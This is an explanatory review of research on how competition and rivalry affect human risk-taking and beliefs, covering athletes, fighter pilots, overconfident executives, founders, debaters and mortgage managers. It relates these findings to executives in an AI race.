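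Weightlifters get three attempts at each of two lifts, and their final score is the sum of their best successful attempt at each. A heavier weight scores more, but the attempt is more likely to fail, and a failed attempt scores nothing. A public board shows every attempt, so lifters know their interim rank when they choose the next weight.

Lifters announced heavier weights as their rank fell from first to sixth. The difference between those two places was at least 1.8 kg in the preferred estimates, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Below sixth place the extra weight shrank, and after 17th place lifters took about as much risk as they did when leading. The biggest jumps between neighbouring ranks were from first to second and from third to fourth, where a lifter is just short of the gold medal or of any medal.

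The contest over luck from the previous section can produce the same shape. Suppose a contestant can double the standard deviation of the difference in luck from 1 to 2, but no further. Doing so raises the chance of winning by only 2 percentage points for someone a tenth of a unit behind and by 15 points for someone one unit behind. For someone four units behind, the gain is again 2 points, because even a large gamble would rarely be enough. If this holds for companies, the most reckless may be those just behind the leader, not those in last place.

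Genakos and Pagliero compared each lifter with themselves at different stages of a single competition, so talent and training cannot explain the pattern. They also controlled for the weight and outcome of the previous attempt, and used earlier attempts to separate the effect of rank from whatever had just changed it. This last step works only if nothing unobserved carries over from one attempt to the next. A sore shoulder would carry over and could lower both a lifter's rank and the next weight they choose.

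Lifters near the top also underperformed. A lifter attempting the same weight was at least 10 percent more likely to succeed when ranked sixth than when ranked first. Genakos and Pagliero doubt that leaders try less hard, since leaders have the most to gain from each place, and attribute the failures to psychological pressure. Failures were also more common in closer and more prestigious competitions.

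This second finding makes the first harder to interpret. If lifters perform better away from the lead, and they or their coaches know it, a lifter in sixth place may announce a heavier weight partly because they correctly expect the lift to be easier. So even in data this clean, a change in behaviour doesn't necessarily mean a greater appetite for risk.

In *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, Nishihata and Otani (2024) studied a large archive of official bench press competitions, in which amateurs lift for no prize money. Lifters declare their weights in sequence and can see what their rivals have done, so the researchers could tell whether the pressure on a lifter came from a rival who might overtake them or from one they might overtake.

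Pressure led lifters to attempt heavier weights, whether a lower-ranked rival was threatening to pass them or they were trying to pass a higher-ranked one. They were slightly more likely to succeed when threatened from below, perhaps because they were defending their rank, and less likely to succeed when trying to move up, especially on the third and final attempt.

Lifters' responses to pressure varied a lot. Men raised their weights more than women did, while women's success rates fell more sharply when they were chasing someone ranked above them. Lifters who had met the same rivals repeatedly were more sensitive to pressure. When Nishihata and Otani simulated competitions without pressure, many lifters chose lighter weights yet succeeded less often, although some did better. Pressure seems to have helped many of them concentrate, so it would be wrong to treat every response to competition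 as a mistake.

Contests between teams offer contrary evidence. In one natural experiment, professional teams with clear incentives to win competed over two stages from unequal starting positions. Existing theory predicts that an early lead will make a team try harder or sabotage its opponents, and that a team with nothing to lose will take more risk in the final stage. The results supported none of these predictions. Part of the reason may be that opponents can respond when a team gambles, whereas a lifter faces only a bar. Companies are more like the teams, since their rivals can also respond.

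### Crowding and crashes

A contestant in the lead may still feel a lot of pressure if many others are close behind. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, studied this in NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, where crashes are a visible sign of risk. They argue that drivers take more risks when more competitors could overtake them, and that the number of these competitors matters more than the number the drivers could overtake.

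This fits the AI race model in which the strongest team cuts its precautions because the runner-up is close. Dangerous driving can likewise make a car faster, which helps a driver hold a position as much as gain one.

Other evidence on position in NASCAR is less clear. In *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style*, O'Roark, Wood and Demblowski (2012) studied the Chase, a playoff in the last part of the season. Accidents increased once the Chase began, but the increase was spread across the field and did not depend on how far drivers were from the leaders of their group. O'Roark and colleagues note that this contradicts tournament theory. However, crashes are an imperfect measure of one driver's choices, because a reckless driver can also wreck a careful driver's car.

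Formula One data have similar measurement problems, but they identify which two drivers collided. Pacific Standard's *A New Study on Racetrack Collisions Shows How Competition Escalates Into Conflict* describes research led by Henning Piezunka on races from 1970 to 2014. Collisions were more likely between drivers of similar age, among stronger performers and where the pattern of competition was stable. The researchers think drivers of similar status are prone to collide because they disagree about which of them is superior.

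### Facing a particular rival

Some opponents matter more to a competitor than others, even when the standings and prizes are the same. To, Kilduff and colleagues (2018), in *Going for It on Fourth Down*, tested whether American football teams take more risks against their traditional rivals. They used every regular-season National Football League game from 2002 to 2010, focusing on two decisions that offer a clear choice between a safe and a risky option.

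The first decision comes on fourth down, a team's last attempt to gain the required distance. The team can kick the ball, which is the cautious choice, or "go for it", which gives the opponent a better position if the attempt fails. The second comes after a touchdown, when a team can kick for one extra point, which succeeds 99 percent of the time, or try a play worth two points, which succeeds 46 percent of the time. The average payoffs are close, at 0.99 and 0.91 points.

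| Decision | Against other teams | Against rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Going for it on fourth down | 12.10% | 12.96% |
| Trying for two points | 4.86% | 6.67% |

These estimates adjust for the score, the time left, the teams' rankings and whether they play in the same division. The effect on two-point attempts is fairly large in relative terms, but the effect on fourth downs is under one percentage point. The fourth-down effect was also statistically significant only after adjusting for team and year, which compares each team with its own usual behaviour. Being behind in the score seems to matter more than rivalry. In the raw data, going for it on fourth down had a correlation of 0.20 with being behind and of less than 0.01 with rivalry. The number of teams that could overtake a team in its division made no significant difference, unlike crowding in NASCAR.

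Some pairs of teams may also have become famous rivals partly because they took risks against each other, since daring decisions make memorable games. To and colleagues identified rivalries from a list by sports analysts, counts of web pages and a survey of fans. The analysts made their list in 2011, after the games had taken place.

A laboratory experiment by To and colleagues supports the view that rivalry precedes risk-taking. Participants who competed face to face with a rival took more risk. The researchers attributed this to participants focusing more on possible gains than on possible losses, and to their heightened physical arousal, which may make it harder to think a decision through.

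### Fighter pilots and the success of a former comrade

German fighter pilots in the Second World War risked their lives, whereas a football coach whose gamble fails loses only a game. Many of the pilots watched one another's scores closely. When the air force's commander summoned the leading pilot Werner Mölders to Berlin for three days, Mölders agreed to go only if his closest competitor, Adolf Galland, was grounded for the same period, and the commander accepted.

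*Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2022) studies more than 5,000 of these pilots. The armed forces' daily bulletin, carried by radio and newspapers, occasionally praised a soldier by name. Only about 1,200 of the 18 million men who served were mentioned this way. The study examines how a mention affected pilots who had once flown in the honoured man's squadron but had since moved to a different one. His current squadron mates would have been a poor test because they faced the same weather and the same enemy as he did.

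In a normal month, these former comrades shot down 0.7 planes and had a 2.7 percent chance of dying. In the month of the announcement, they shot down 1.4 planes and their chance of dying rose above 4.1 percent.

The former comrades of honoured pilots may have been improving anyway. Ager and colleagues therefore also followed the former comrades of pilots with similar recent records whom the bulletin could have honoured but did not. After the announcement, the comrades of honoured pilots shot down about 0.46 more planes a month than this comparison group, and their risk of leaving the records permanently was 2.1 times as high. Leaving usually meant death, though some men had been captured or badly wounded. The results were similar when the honoured pilot and his former comrade were based hundreds of miles apart, so a shared change in fighting conditions is an unlikely explanation. However,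 the propaganda staff did not choose names at random, and matching can only account for differences that the records show.

The average effect hides a large difference between the best pilots and the rest.

| After a former comrade's honour | Bottom 80% of pilots | Top 20% of pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Extra planes shot down per month | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Increase relative to the group's average | 47% | 42% |
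| Increase in the monthly risk of being lost | 164% | 82% |

Few top pilots were lost, so the 82 percent figure is too uncertain to distinguish from no increase. Ager, Bursztyn and Voth wrote in an earlier version that the best pilots "died no more frequently", which is stronger than the later figures justify. But the result for ordinary pilots is clear. They gained about a quarter of a victory a month, and their risk of being lost more than doubled.

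Some of the added danger came from flying more combat missions. Ager and colleagues examined surviving flight logs from 14 pilots with an honoured comrade and found that combat missions initially rose from 50–60 percent of their flights to more than 75 percent. But the risk of being lost also rose by more than five percentage points for each day on which a pilot scored a victory. This suggests that pilots were taking greater risks in the air, perhaps by staying in fights they would normally have left.

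The pattern of who reacted suggests that the pilots were driven by rivalry rather than a wish for rewards. The number of mentions was not fixed, so one pilot's honour did not reduce another's chance of receiving one. When the bulletin honoured any pilot, the risk of being lost rose by about 16 to 22 percent across the air force, and his former comrades faced a further increase of about 75 percent. These comrades reacted more strongly if they came from the same part of Germany as he did. They reacted less if many of the other pilots they knew had also served with him, whereas men trying to impress their friends would be expected to react more.

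Ager and colleagues conclude that the pilots felt a private need to restore their standing relative to someone they knew. Heads of competing companies often know one another too, and some have worked together. The pilots took more risks even though they, unlike these executives, bore most of the added danger themselves. An executive who feels the same need has less reason to hold back if the gamble mainly endangers other people.

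### Whether the danger looked smaller

The data on funds and companies cannot show whether people who took more risk had come to see less danger in it, because share prices would swing just as much either way.

To and colleagues came closest to measuring perceived risk when they had 100 football fans rate how risky the two plays were. The fans put both above the middle of a seven-point scale, but this was only a check that the plays count as risky. Nobody asked the coaches, or tested whether the same play looks less risky against a rival. In the laboratory, rivalry made people concentrate on gains, which could mean that they notice danger less, but could equally mean that they notice it and care less.

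The Formula One study is weak evidence that racing drivers take danger into account. Collisions were more likely in safe weather than in dangerous weather, as would be expected if drivers raced each other more aggressively when a crash seemed less likely to hurt them. But rain also spreads cars out and slows them down, which could explain the pattern even if drivers made no such judgement.

Heinz Knoke, a pilot who shot down 33 planes, wrote in his diary that his old comrades' scores had climbed since he moved to another front, and that it was a "keen disappointment" not to have stayed with them. In 1943 he landed with a broken spar, a main support of the wing, and then saw American bombers overhead. An inspector warned him not to fly, but Knoke had the plane refuelled and rearmed, took off, destroyed a bomber and crash-landed. His account does not settle whether he disagreed with the inspector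 about the danger or decided that the bomber was worth it. He also survived to publish his account, whereas more than half of the pilots in the data are known to have died.

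## Overconfidence and who reaches the top

Every chief executive has come through some kind of contest, so selection could fill a competitive industry with leaders who underrate danger. To test this, researchers need to identify which executives misjudge risk and know what kind of misjudgement they are measuring.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) separated three errors that researchers had often treated as one. A student who believes they got five quiz questions right, but got three, has overestimated their performance. A student who thinks they came top of the class, when half the class did better, has overplaced themselves. Overprecision means being too sure of a belief, even a pessimistic one. If 100 students are each at least 90 percent sure that they scored below five, and 20 of them scored above five, the students are overprecise.

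People often make one of these errors without the others. On hard tasks, they tend to overestimate their own performance but believe that they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to do the reverse. Moore and Healy argue that this happens because people know little about their own performance and even less about other people's. Suppose a student expects to score five out of ten on a quiz, but it turns out to be very hard and they score one. Unsure how badly it went, they might guess that they scored two and that others scored three.

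Overprecision bears most directly on catastrophic risk, because an overprecise person draws the range of possible outcomes too narrowly, and a catastrophe lies at the far edge of that range. Overestimation also matters, for example if an executive overrates the engineers' ability to catch a fault. So does overplacement, if each company in a race thinks it is the safest. Moore and Healy found that overprecision was the most persistent of the three. But they cite evidence that people overestimate some rare risks, such as dying in the coming year, so executives don't necessarily underrate every unlikely disaster.

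### What finance chiefs expect

Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, measured overprecision by surveying finance executives, mostly chief financial officers of American companies, every quarter from 2001 to 2011. The executives predicted the S&P 500's return over the next year. They also gave a range, with a 10% chance that the return would fall below it and a 10% chance that it would rise above it.

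The return should have landed between the two figures 80 percent of the time, but did so only 36 percent. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80 percent of actual one-year returns spanned 42.2 points.

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the survey and found that the executives weren't too optimistic on average, since the average forecast and the average return were both about 5 percent. But their ranges were too narrow, implying a standard deviation of 5.5 points when the actual figure was 17.1. If returns follow a bell curve, an executive with the average forecast and range would put the chance of losing more than 20 percent at about 3 in a million. With the actual standard deviation, the chance is about 7 percent.

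Experience helped only a little. After a return fell outside their range, executives widened their next range by about 2 points on average, from 3 points after their first miss to nothing by their ninth. Boutros and colleagues think this pattern fits people who learn sensibly from evidence but start out far too sure, so that each surprise counts for little. None of the 280 executives surveyed in early 2008 gave a range that included the next year's crash, and from late 2011 only 24 percent of ranges contained the actual return. These executives found out every year whether they had been right, but someone who is overprecise about a catastrophe may get no such correction until it happens.

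This is evidence about beliefs, which the studies of funds, athletes and pilots don't provide. However, usually only 5 to 8 percent of the people contacted responded, and forecasting a share index is very different from judging whether a product is safe. Executives who gave narrow ranges for the market also gave narrow ranges for their own companies' projects, so the error probably isn't confined to share prices. Their companies seemed to invest and borrow more, though Ben-David and colleagues could not establish that overprecision was the cause.

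### Options that a cautious executive would cash in

Researchers usually study chief executives' overconfidence through their stock options, which give them the right to buy company shares at a fixed price, typically for ten years. Executives' pay and reputation already depend on the company, and they cannot sell the options or bet against its shares. A cautious executive should therefore exercise the options once the share price has risen far enough, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) classified executives as overconfident if they habitually failed to do this.

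One of their tests looked at options in their fifth year, when the share price was more than 67 percent above the fixed price. Of the 113 chief executives who had at least two chances to cash in such options, 58 repeatedly didn't. Another test counted anyone who kept an option until its final year, as 85 of 661 did. The share of executives who count as overconfident is therefore about half or about an eighth, depending on the test. This makes the method better for comparing executives than for estimating how common overconfidence is.

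Malmendier and Tate (2007) found in *Who Makes Acquisitions?* that chief executives who held options into the final year had 65 percent higher odds of buying another company in a given year than other chief executives. Investors apparently thought less of their deals, since their companies' shares fell by an average of 0.90 percent around the announcement of a bid, compared with 0.12 percent for other chief executives.

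Executives who held options past the 67 percent mark did not gain by it on average, and they beat the S&P 500 only about 46 percent of the time. Holding should have paid off if they had done it because they knew something good about the company that investors didn't. The link with acquisitions was also statistically clear only among executives who lost money by waiting, although Malmendier and Tate could not show that this group differed from those who gained.

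Tolerance for risk is harder to rule out, since someone who doesn't mind risk might keep their options and buy other companies. Malmendier and Tate reply that such a person would have no reason to prefer paying in cash or to buy companies in unrelated industries, as the option holders tended to do. They add that investors should welcome bids from an executive who is merely indifferent to risk. These replies count against the simplest version of the objection, but an executive who enjoys risk could still make bad deals.

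Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, point out that executives may also keep their stock options to delay tax or because the board won't let them sell. To check what the measure captures, they used a consulting firm's personality ratings of 67 people who became chief executives of public companies. The nine who held options to the end scored lower on listening, openness to criticism, calm under pressure and analytical skill, which fits psychologists' descriptions of overconfident people. This group is very small, and the consultants did not rate overconfidence itself. But they usually rated people before they got the job, so the job probably didn't produce these traits.

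The main problem with using this measure to study catastrophic risk is that it captures the wrong kind of overconfidence. An option is worth more when the share price swings widely, because its holder gains from a rise and can let the option lapse after a fall. An overprecise executive expects smaller swings and so has less reason to keep the option. Malmendier and Tate accordingly say that their measure identifies executives who overrate their skill. They also designed it to detect a lasting trait, so it is little help in determining whether rivalry makes an executive more overconfident.

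### Promoting whoever gets the best result

In *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, Goel and Thakor (2008) showed how promotion could fill the top jobs with people who underrate risk. In their model, managers compete to become chief executive, and the board judges them by their results because it can't observe their ability directly.

In this model, each manager chooses how much risk to take. A riskier project has a better chance of an outstanding result, but managers dislike risk, so those who see it accurately limit how much they take. Overconfident managers are those who underestimate a project's risk, so they take more. Many of their riskier projects fail, but those that succeed are among the best results in the company, and the board promotes the managers behind them.

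A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 managers have equal ability and their results average zero. Ninety judge risk accurately and choose projects with a standard deviation of 1, while ten underrate risk and choose projects with a standard deviation of 2. If results follow a bell curve, the expected number of managers who beat each target is as follows.

| Target | Accurate managers above it | Overconfident managers above it | Overconfident share |
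|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 3.1 | 18% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 85% |

Overconfident managers make up a tenth of the company but most of those with exceptional results. When competition is fiercer and only a more extreme result wins, the winner is therefore more likely to be overconfident, even though nobody's beliefs have changed. Overconfident managers are just as overrepresented among those with the worst results. Ben-David and colleagues summarize the model this way: overconfident managers end up either at the top or fired, while the others end up in the middle.

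A board that understands all this may still promote them. Goel and Thakor found that an overconfident manager has the better chance of promotion even when the board is trying to maximize the company's value. A chief executive who dislikes risk may turn down gambles that shareholders would want, and some overconfidence offsets that caution. Too much of it destroys value, because such a leader makes bad investments and gathers too little information, and the board in the model fires them. (Laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the oversight of American public companies, may restrain them too.)

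However, the amount of overconfidence that suits shareholders may be far too much for everyone else. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so a board acting for them has little reason to reject a candidate who underrates harm to outsiders.

Some evidence fits this account. *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* reports that a disproportionate number of overconfident chief executives work in innovative industries and retire from them. But this may be because bold people prefer those industries. A better test would be to measure managers' overconfidence before a promotion contest and then see who wins.

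### Overrating yourself can make you cautious

Goel and Thakor's result depends on overconfident managers underrating risk. People who overrate their own ability may behave quite differently. Jacober and Santos-Pinto show this in *Less Risk, More Effort*, using a model in which two contestants first choose how much risk to take and then how hard to work.

In their numerical example, each contestant chooses whether luck has a standard deviation of 2 or 4. Two contestants who judge their own output accurately both choose 4 to save effort, as in Hvide's model. But if both overrate their own output by one unit, both choose 2, because each believes they are ahead, and they work almost twice as hard. If the bias is below about 0.9 units, they still choose 4, and if it is very large, they put in little effort.

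If only one contestant is overconfident, that contestant works less than the one who judges their own ability accurately and is more likely to lose. The two models therefore suggest that contests select for people who underrate risk and against people who overrate their ability. Real executives may do both, and studies based on stock options mostly detect executives who overrate their ability.

### Patents and bad loans

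Studies of companies suggest that competition increases the effects of overconfidence. *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (Galasso and Simcoe, 2011) used the stock option measure and found that companies with overconfident chief executives produced more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The difference was larger in more competitive industries, as the paper's model had predicted. In that model, chief executives innovate to prove their ability, and overconfident ones underestimate the chance of failure.

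Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found that companies with overconfident CEOs had more volatile share prices. These companies also got more patents and citations from a given research budget, but only in innovative industries. A board in one of those industries might therefore be right to want an overconfident leader.

Overconfidence may have other benefits. Banerjee, Dai and colleagues note that exaggerated confidence can raise the actual chance of success, and Malmendier and Tate suggest that it may make a company's threats more credible or attract like-minded employees. An AI company with an overconfident leader might invent more, including better safety methods, but still take more risk with its inventions.

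The evidence from banking is less favourable. Ho and colleagues (2016), in *CEO Overconfidence and Financial Crisis*, found that banks with overconfident chief executives were more likely to loosen lending standards and borrow more before a crisis. During the crisis, these banks generally suffered larger increases in loan defaults and were more likely to fail or replace their chief executive. Bank failure is closer to catastrophic risk than patents are, because it can hurt people who never dealt with the bank. The findings also suggest that the caution in Jacober and Santos-Pinto's model doesn't extend to bankers in a boom, perhaps because they competed by lending more.

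None of these studies assigned chief executives to companies at random. A bank that already wanted to grow quickly may have hired a bold leader to do it.

### Entering a crowded contest

People also select themselves by deciding which contests to enter. In an experiment in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999), participants chose whether to enter a market with room for only a few winners. The top-ranked entrants shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. The ranking depended on chance in some rounds and on skill at a quiz or puzzle in others.

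More people entered when skill determined their rank than when chance did. According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, the entrants' combined profit was positive in 77 percent of the rounds ranked by chance but only 40 percent of those ranked by skill. Average combined profit per round fell from $16.87 to −$1.56, which works out at nearly two more losing entrants per round.

Excess entry was even greater when recruiters had told volunteers beforehand that skill would affect their earnings. Camerer and Lovallo called the mistake reference group neglect. Participants seem to have compared themselves with people in general, forgetting that their rivals had also volunteered because they thought they were skilled. Many expected entrants as a group to lose money but expected to profit themselves.

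Entrants may have been acting on a preference for betting on their own competence, which Heath and Tversky described in 1991, rather than overrating themselves. Entry also depends on how hard the task looks. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, describes a later experiment in which too few people entered when the market looked difficult, as Moore and Healy's theory would predict. A contest to build a new technology could therefore attract too many companies or too few, depending on how hard it looks to potential founders.

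### Founders

Several frontier AI companies are run by founders, who were not promoted into the job, so research on people who start businesses applies to them most directly. In Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg's survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs, 81 percent put their own chance of success at 70 percent or more, and a third were certain they would succeed. Only 39 percent put the chance at 70 percent or more for a business like theirs.

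The people who start companies can also be those who perceive less risk, even when nobody is biased. Suppose a technology has a 3 percent chance of causing a disaster, and potential founders' estimates are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If only those who estimate the risk at below 2 percent start a company, about one in six will do so, and their average estimate will be about 1.5 percent, half the true figure. But fear can draw people in too, through something like Tan's "saviour premium", so the founders of AI companies could be more worried than most people in their field.

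Goel and Thakor's argument partly applies to founders, with investors in place of the board. If investors back many start-ups and only a few become very large, the founders of those few will disproportionately be people who took extreme gambles. Bernardo and Welch used a similar evolutionary argument in 2001 to explain why overconfidence persists among entrepreneurs. A board can remove a promoted chief executive who turns out to be dangerously overconfident, but it may be unable to remove a founder who controls enough votes.

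The measures apply less well to founders. A founder may keep a large stake to keep control, so holding shares is weak evidence of how they see the future. Ben-David and colleagues surveyed finance executives, and founders may be better or worse than them at judging extreme outcomes.

Selection also works only at particular moments, such as when someone starts a company or wins a promotion. It could explain why a founder saw little danger at the start. If the same founder's estimate of the danger fell as rivals drew closer, the cause would have to be new evidence or self-persuasion.

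## How people come to believe what helps them compete

An executive in a race may spend much of the week persuading investors, recruits and regulators that the company should go ahead. Arguing for a position can change what the arguer privately believes, an effect called self-persuasion. In wishful thinking, people underestimate the chance of something unpleasant because the thought of it makes them anxious. Either effect could lead an executive to see less risk without any new evidence.

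Researchers have tested both effects in experiments that randomly vary people's motives and pay them for accurate answers. These experiments therefore show more clearly than any study of funds, athletes or chief executives that stakes can change beliefs as well as choices. But none of them varies the intensity of competition over years, and neither do the studies of what bankers believed before the 2008 financial crisis.

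### Debaters who came to believe their own side

University debating competitions randomly assign each team a side to argue. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) used this in *Self-Persuasion* to test whether debaters come to believe what they have to defend. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Debaters learned their topic and side, prepared for 15 minutes and then, just before speaking, estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. In a debate about freedom of movement in the European Union, for example, one statement was that more than 35 percent of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, where countries have mostly abolished border checks. Accurate answers improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize.

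Before debaters knew which side they would argue, the two sides gave the same answers on average. After preparing, debaters rated a fact that helped their case as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. Both sides had moved about equally, so the average debater had shifted by roughly half that amount. Debaters also became more confident in the case itself, and put their side's chance of winning most of the other debates on the same topic 5.9 points higher than their opponents did. This question left out their own debate, so faith in their own skill can't explain the gap. They couldn't have taken their side as a hint about the truth either, because they knew the organisers had chosen it at random.

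After an hour of debate, the gap between the two sides on facts was 5.1 points, and it had changed too little to distinguish from chance. The gap in confidence was slightly wider than before. The debaters had been listening, since they could now list more arguments for the other side. In a survey the next day, about four-fifths of the post-debate gap on facts remained.

At two of the competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues also varied the prize for accuracy.

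| Gap between the two sides before the debate | €5 prize | €50 prize |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.5 points | 8.1 points |
| Confidence in the assigned side | 9.0 points | 5.0 points |

Increasing the money tenfold did not affect people's beliefs about facts. It may have reduced their overconfidence in the side they were assigned, but the difference was not statistically significant.

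Debaters with more years of practice showed less than half the gap on facts that the others did, but experience made no difference to confidence. The judges, mostly experienced debaters themselves, predicted the bias when asked and overestimated its effect on facts. So the bias persists in a community whose senior members know about it.

Part of the cause seems to be that people look mainly for arguments that support their own side. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for 44 percent of the effect on confidence, but only 14 percent of the effect on factual beliefs. Something similar could happen in a company without anyone being dishonest. An executive who asks staff to prepare the case for a launch will hear more reasons to launch than to wait, and may not allow for the fact that the staff were asked to argue one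 side.

The debaters were about 21 years old on average and were judging questions of public policy, not their own products. The size of the effect varied a lot by topic. The debaters' average answers were close to 50 percent, where a shift of 3 or 4 points hardly matters. In the launch example, a fall from 3 percent to 1.5 percent was enough to change the decision. It isn't clear whether arguing for a launch would shift a belief about a rare disaster by the same number of points, by the same proportion, or not at all.

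### Confidence that helps to persuade

Self-persuasion may last because it is useful. The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, since someone who believes a claim shows fewer signs of nervousness while making it. The debating results weakly support this, as debaters whose beliefs already matched their assigned side got slightly higher scores from the judges.

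*Deception and self-deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants took an intelligence test, and some then learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Before trying to persuade anyone, all participants privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, with payments that rewarded honest answers. Those who expected to persuade someone gave estimates about 6 percentage points higher. The researchers also gave participants partly random feedback, which made some more confident than others by chance. In an earlier version of the study (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2016), the more confident participants were more persuasive face to face.

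Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) got the same two results in a separate experiment and also examined how the confidence arises. When participants could look for information about their own performance, those who expected to persuade others searched in ways likely to bring good news. The effect was small, adding about two-thirds of a correct answer to people's estimates of their scores on a 31-question test.

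These experiments are about confidence in one's own ability, not about danger. But when investors or regulators ask whether a hazardous system is safe, they are partly asking about the company's ability to control it. When several companies compete for the same money, a founder who sincerely believes in the company's engineers may raise more of it. The founder then has a reason, though not necessarily a conscious one, to become more confident that the engineers will catch any fault.

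Only one of these findings involves a rival directly. Soldà describes an experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues in which people said they were more confident when this would deter a competitor from entering a tournament. They may have been bluffing, which would change the rival's beliefs but not their own.

### Wishful thinking about a threat

People may also misread evidence because they don't like what it implies. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) showed 60 participants a striped pattern for less than a fifth of a second and asked whether it tilted left or right. One direction meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock a few seconds later. The answer had no effect on the shock, and a correct answer could earn money, so participants had good reason to report what they saw. Yet they were wrong more often when the pattern was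 the threatening one. Three further experiments found the same effect when participants risked losing money instead of being shocked. Across all four experiments, participants correctly identified 78.1 percent of the harmless patterns and 69.8 percent of the threatening ones.

The bias was strongest when the evidence was hardest to read. In the shock experiment it was about 2 points for the easiest patterns and 8 points for the hardest. This matters for catastrophic risk, where the evidence is usually ambiguous because the event has never happened.

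Paying up to 200 times as much for accuracy did not reduce the bias when the patterns appeared only briefly. In one experiment, however, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of the dots on a screen were red or blue. Higher pay reduced wishful thinking among those who responded by working harder and becoming more accurate. Money seems to have helped by getting people to collect better evidence, rather than by making them more honest with themselves about the evidence they had. If that is right, rewarding an executive for judging danger accurately will help most where further testing can reveal the danger.

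A catastrophe is far worse than losing £5, but it may not produce far more wishful thinking. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the threatened loss from 10 pence to £5, participants said they felt more anxious, but their wishful thinking did not clearly increase. Participants also differed consistently from one another, and some leaned toward pessimism throughout. The bias disappeared when the researchers presented the same kind of outcome as a possible gain instead of a loss. Earlier experiments, which mostly involved gains, had produced mixed results, including one positive finding that other researchers could not replicate.

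An executive in a race has at least two things to fear, a disaster and losing to a rival. Wishful thinking about a disaster would make the product look safer and encourage an early launch, while wishful thinking about losing would make the rival look further behind and reduce the pressure to hurry. The experiments threatened people with one thing at a time, so they can't show which effect would be stronger.

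### The homes that mortgage managers bought

The 2008 financial crisis offers evidence about people with much more at stake. In the years before it, securitisation managers bundled mortgages into securities and traded them, which helped feed a boom in American house prices. They may have known a crash was coming and carried on because the business paid well. If so, they perceived the risk accurately, and their incentives alone explain what they did.

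Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at the managers' own homes. They took 400 managers from the attendance list of a large industry conference in early 2006 and traced their homes through public records. They did the same for two comparison groups of 400 people each. The first group was stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders but worked for similar financial firms, and whose incomes also rose in the boom. The second was lawyers outside real estate law, matched to the managers by age and place of work, who served as a sample of wealthy people in general.

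Someone who expects house prices to crash can sell their home or at least avoid buying another. The managers did neither during the peak years of 2004 to 2006. They differed most from the analysts in 2005.

| Transactions in 2005 per 100 homeowners | Securitisation managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying an extra home or moving to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
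| Selling a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and for owning several homes, the managers still bought significantly more than the analysts that year, though not significantly more than the lawyers. Their buying was strongest in Southern California, where the boom was especially large. Over the decade, their trading left them worse off than if they had kept the homes they owned in 2000, and this loss was 2.7 percentage points greater than the analysts'.

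Large bonuses could explain some of this buying, since the managers' incomes had risen faster than the analysts'. But a manager who saw the crash coming should also have seen that the bonuses would end, and the managers did not buy cheaper homes relative to their incomes. The managers might also have planned to leave their lenders with the losses. If so, they would probably have borrowed more heavily against their homes than the other groups did, and there was little sign of that. Some managers may have bet against housing through other investments, which Cheng and colleagues could not see, although such bets were difficult and costly to make.

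The managers' purchases therefore count strongly against the idea that most of them privately expected a crash. It is harder to establish whether they had talked themselves out of expecting one, because they may just have been wrong. Cheng and colleagues accept that even someone who weighed all the available information sensibly might have missed the bubble. The whole trade may also have relied on the same bad forecasts. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) cites research by Christopher Foote and colleagues on banks that kept many mortgage securities on their own books. The banks' analysts understood fairly well how the securities would perform if house prices fell, but they thought a fall was very unlikely. An employee who took that probability from a standard forecast could have been wrong without having any motive to believe it.

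A comparison within the group helps separate these explanations. Of the 400 managers, 161 worked for firms that issued and sold the securities and 239 for firms that invested in them. Forecasts that the whole trade shared should have misled both groups, but the sellers' housing trades did worse by about 6 percentage points. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that self-persuasion may have played a part, since a seller's job is to convince buyers. This fits, but the managers were not randomly assigned to their jobs, and people who were already enthusiastic about housing may have been drawn to selling mortgages.

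Some people in the trade were certainly cynical about what they sold, and lawsuits later revealed emails calling mortgage securities garbage. But a trader can think a particular security is terrible and still believe that house prices across the country are safe. The home purchases are evidence only of what people in the trade believed about house prices in general.

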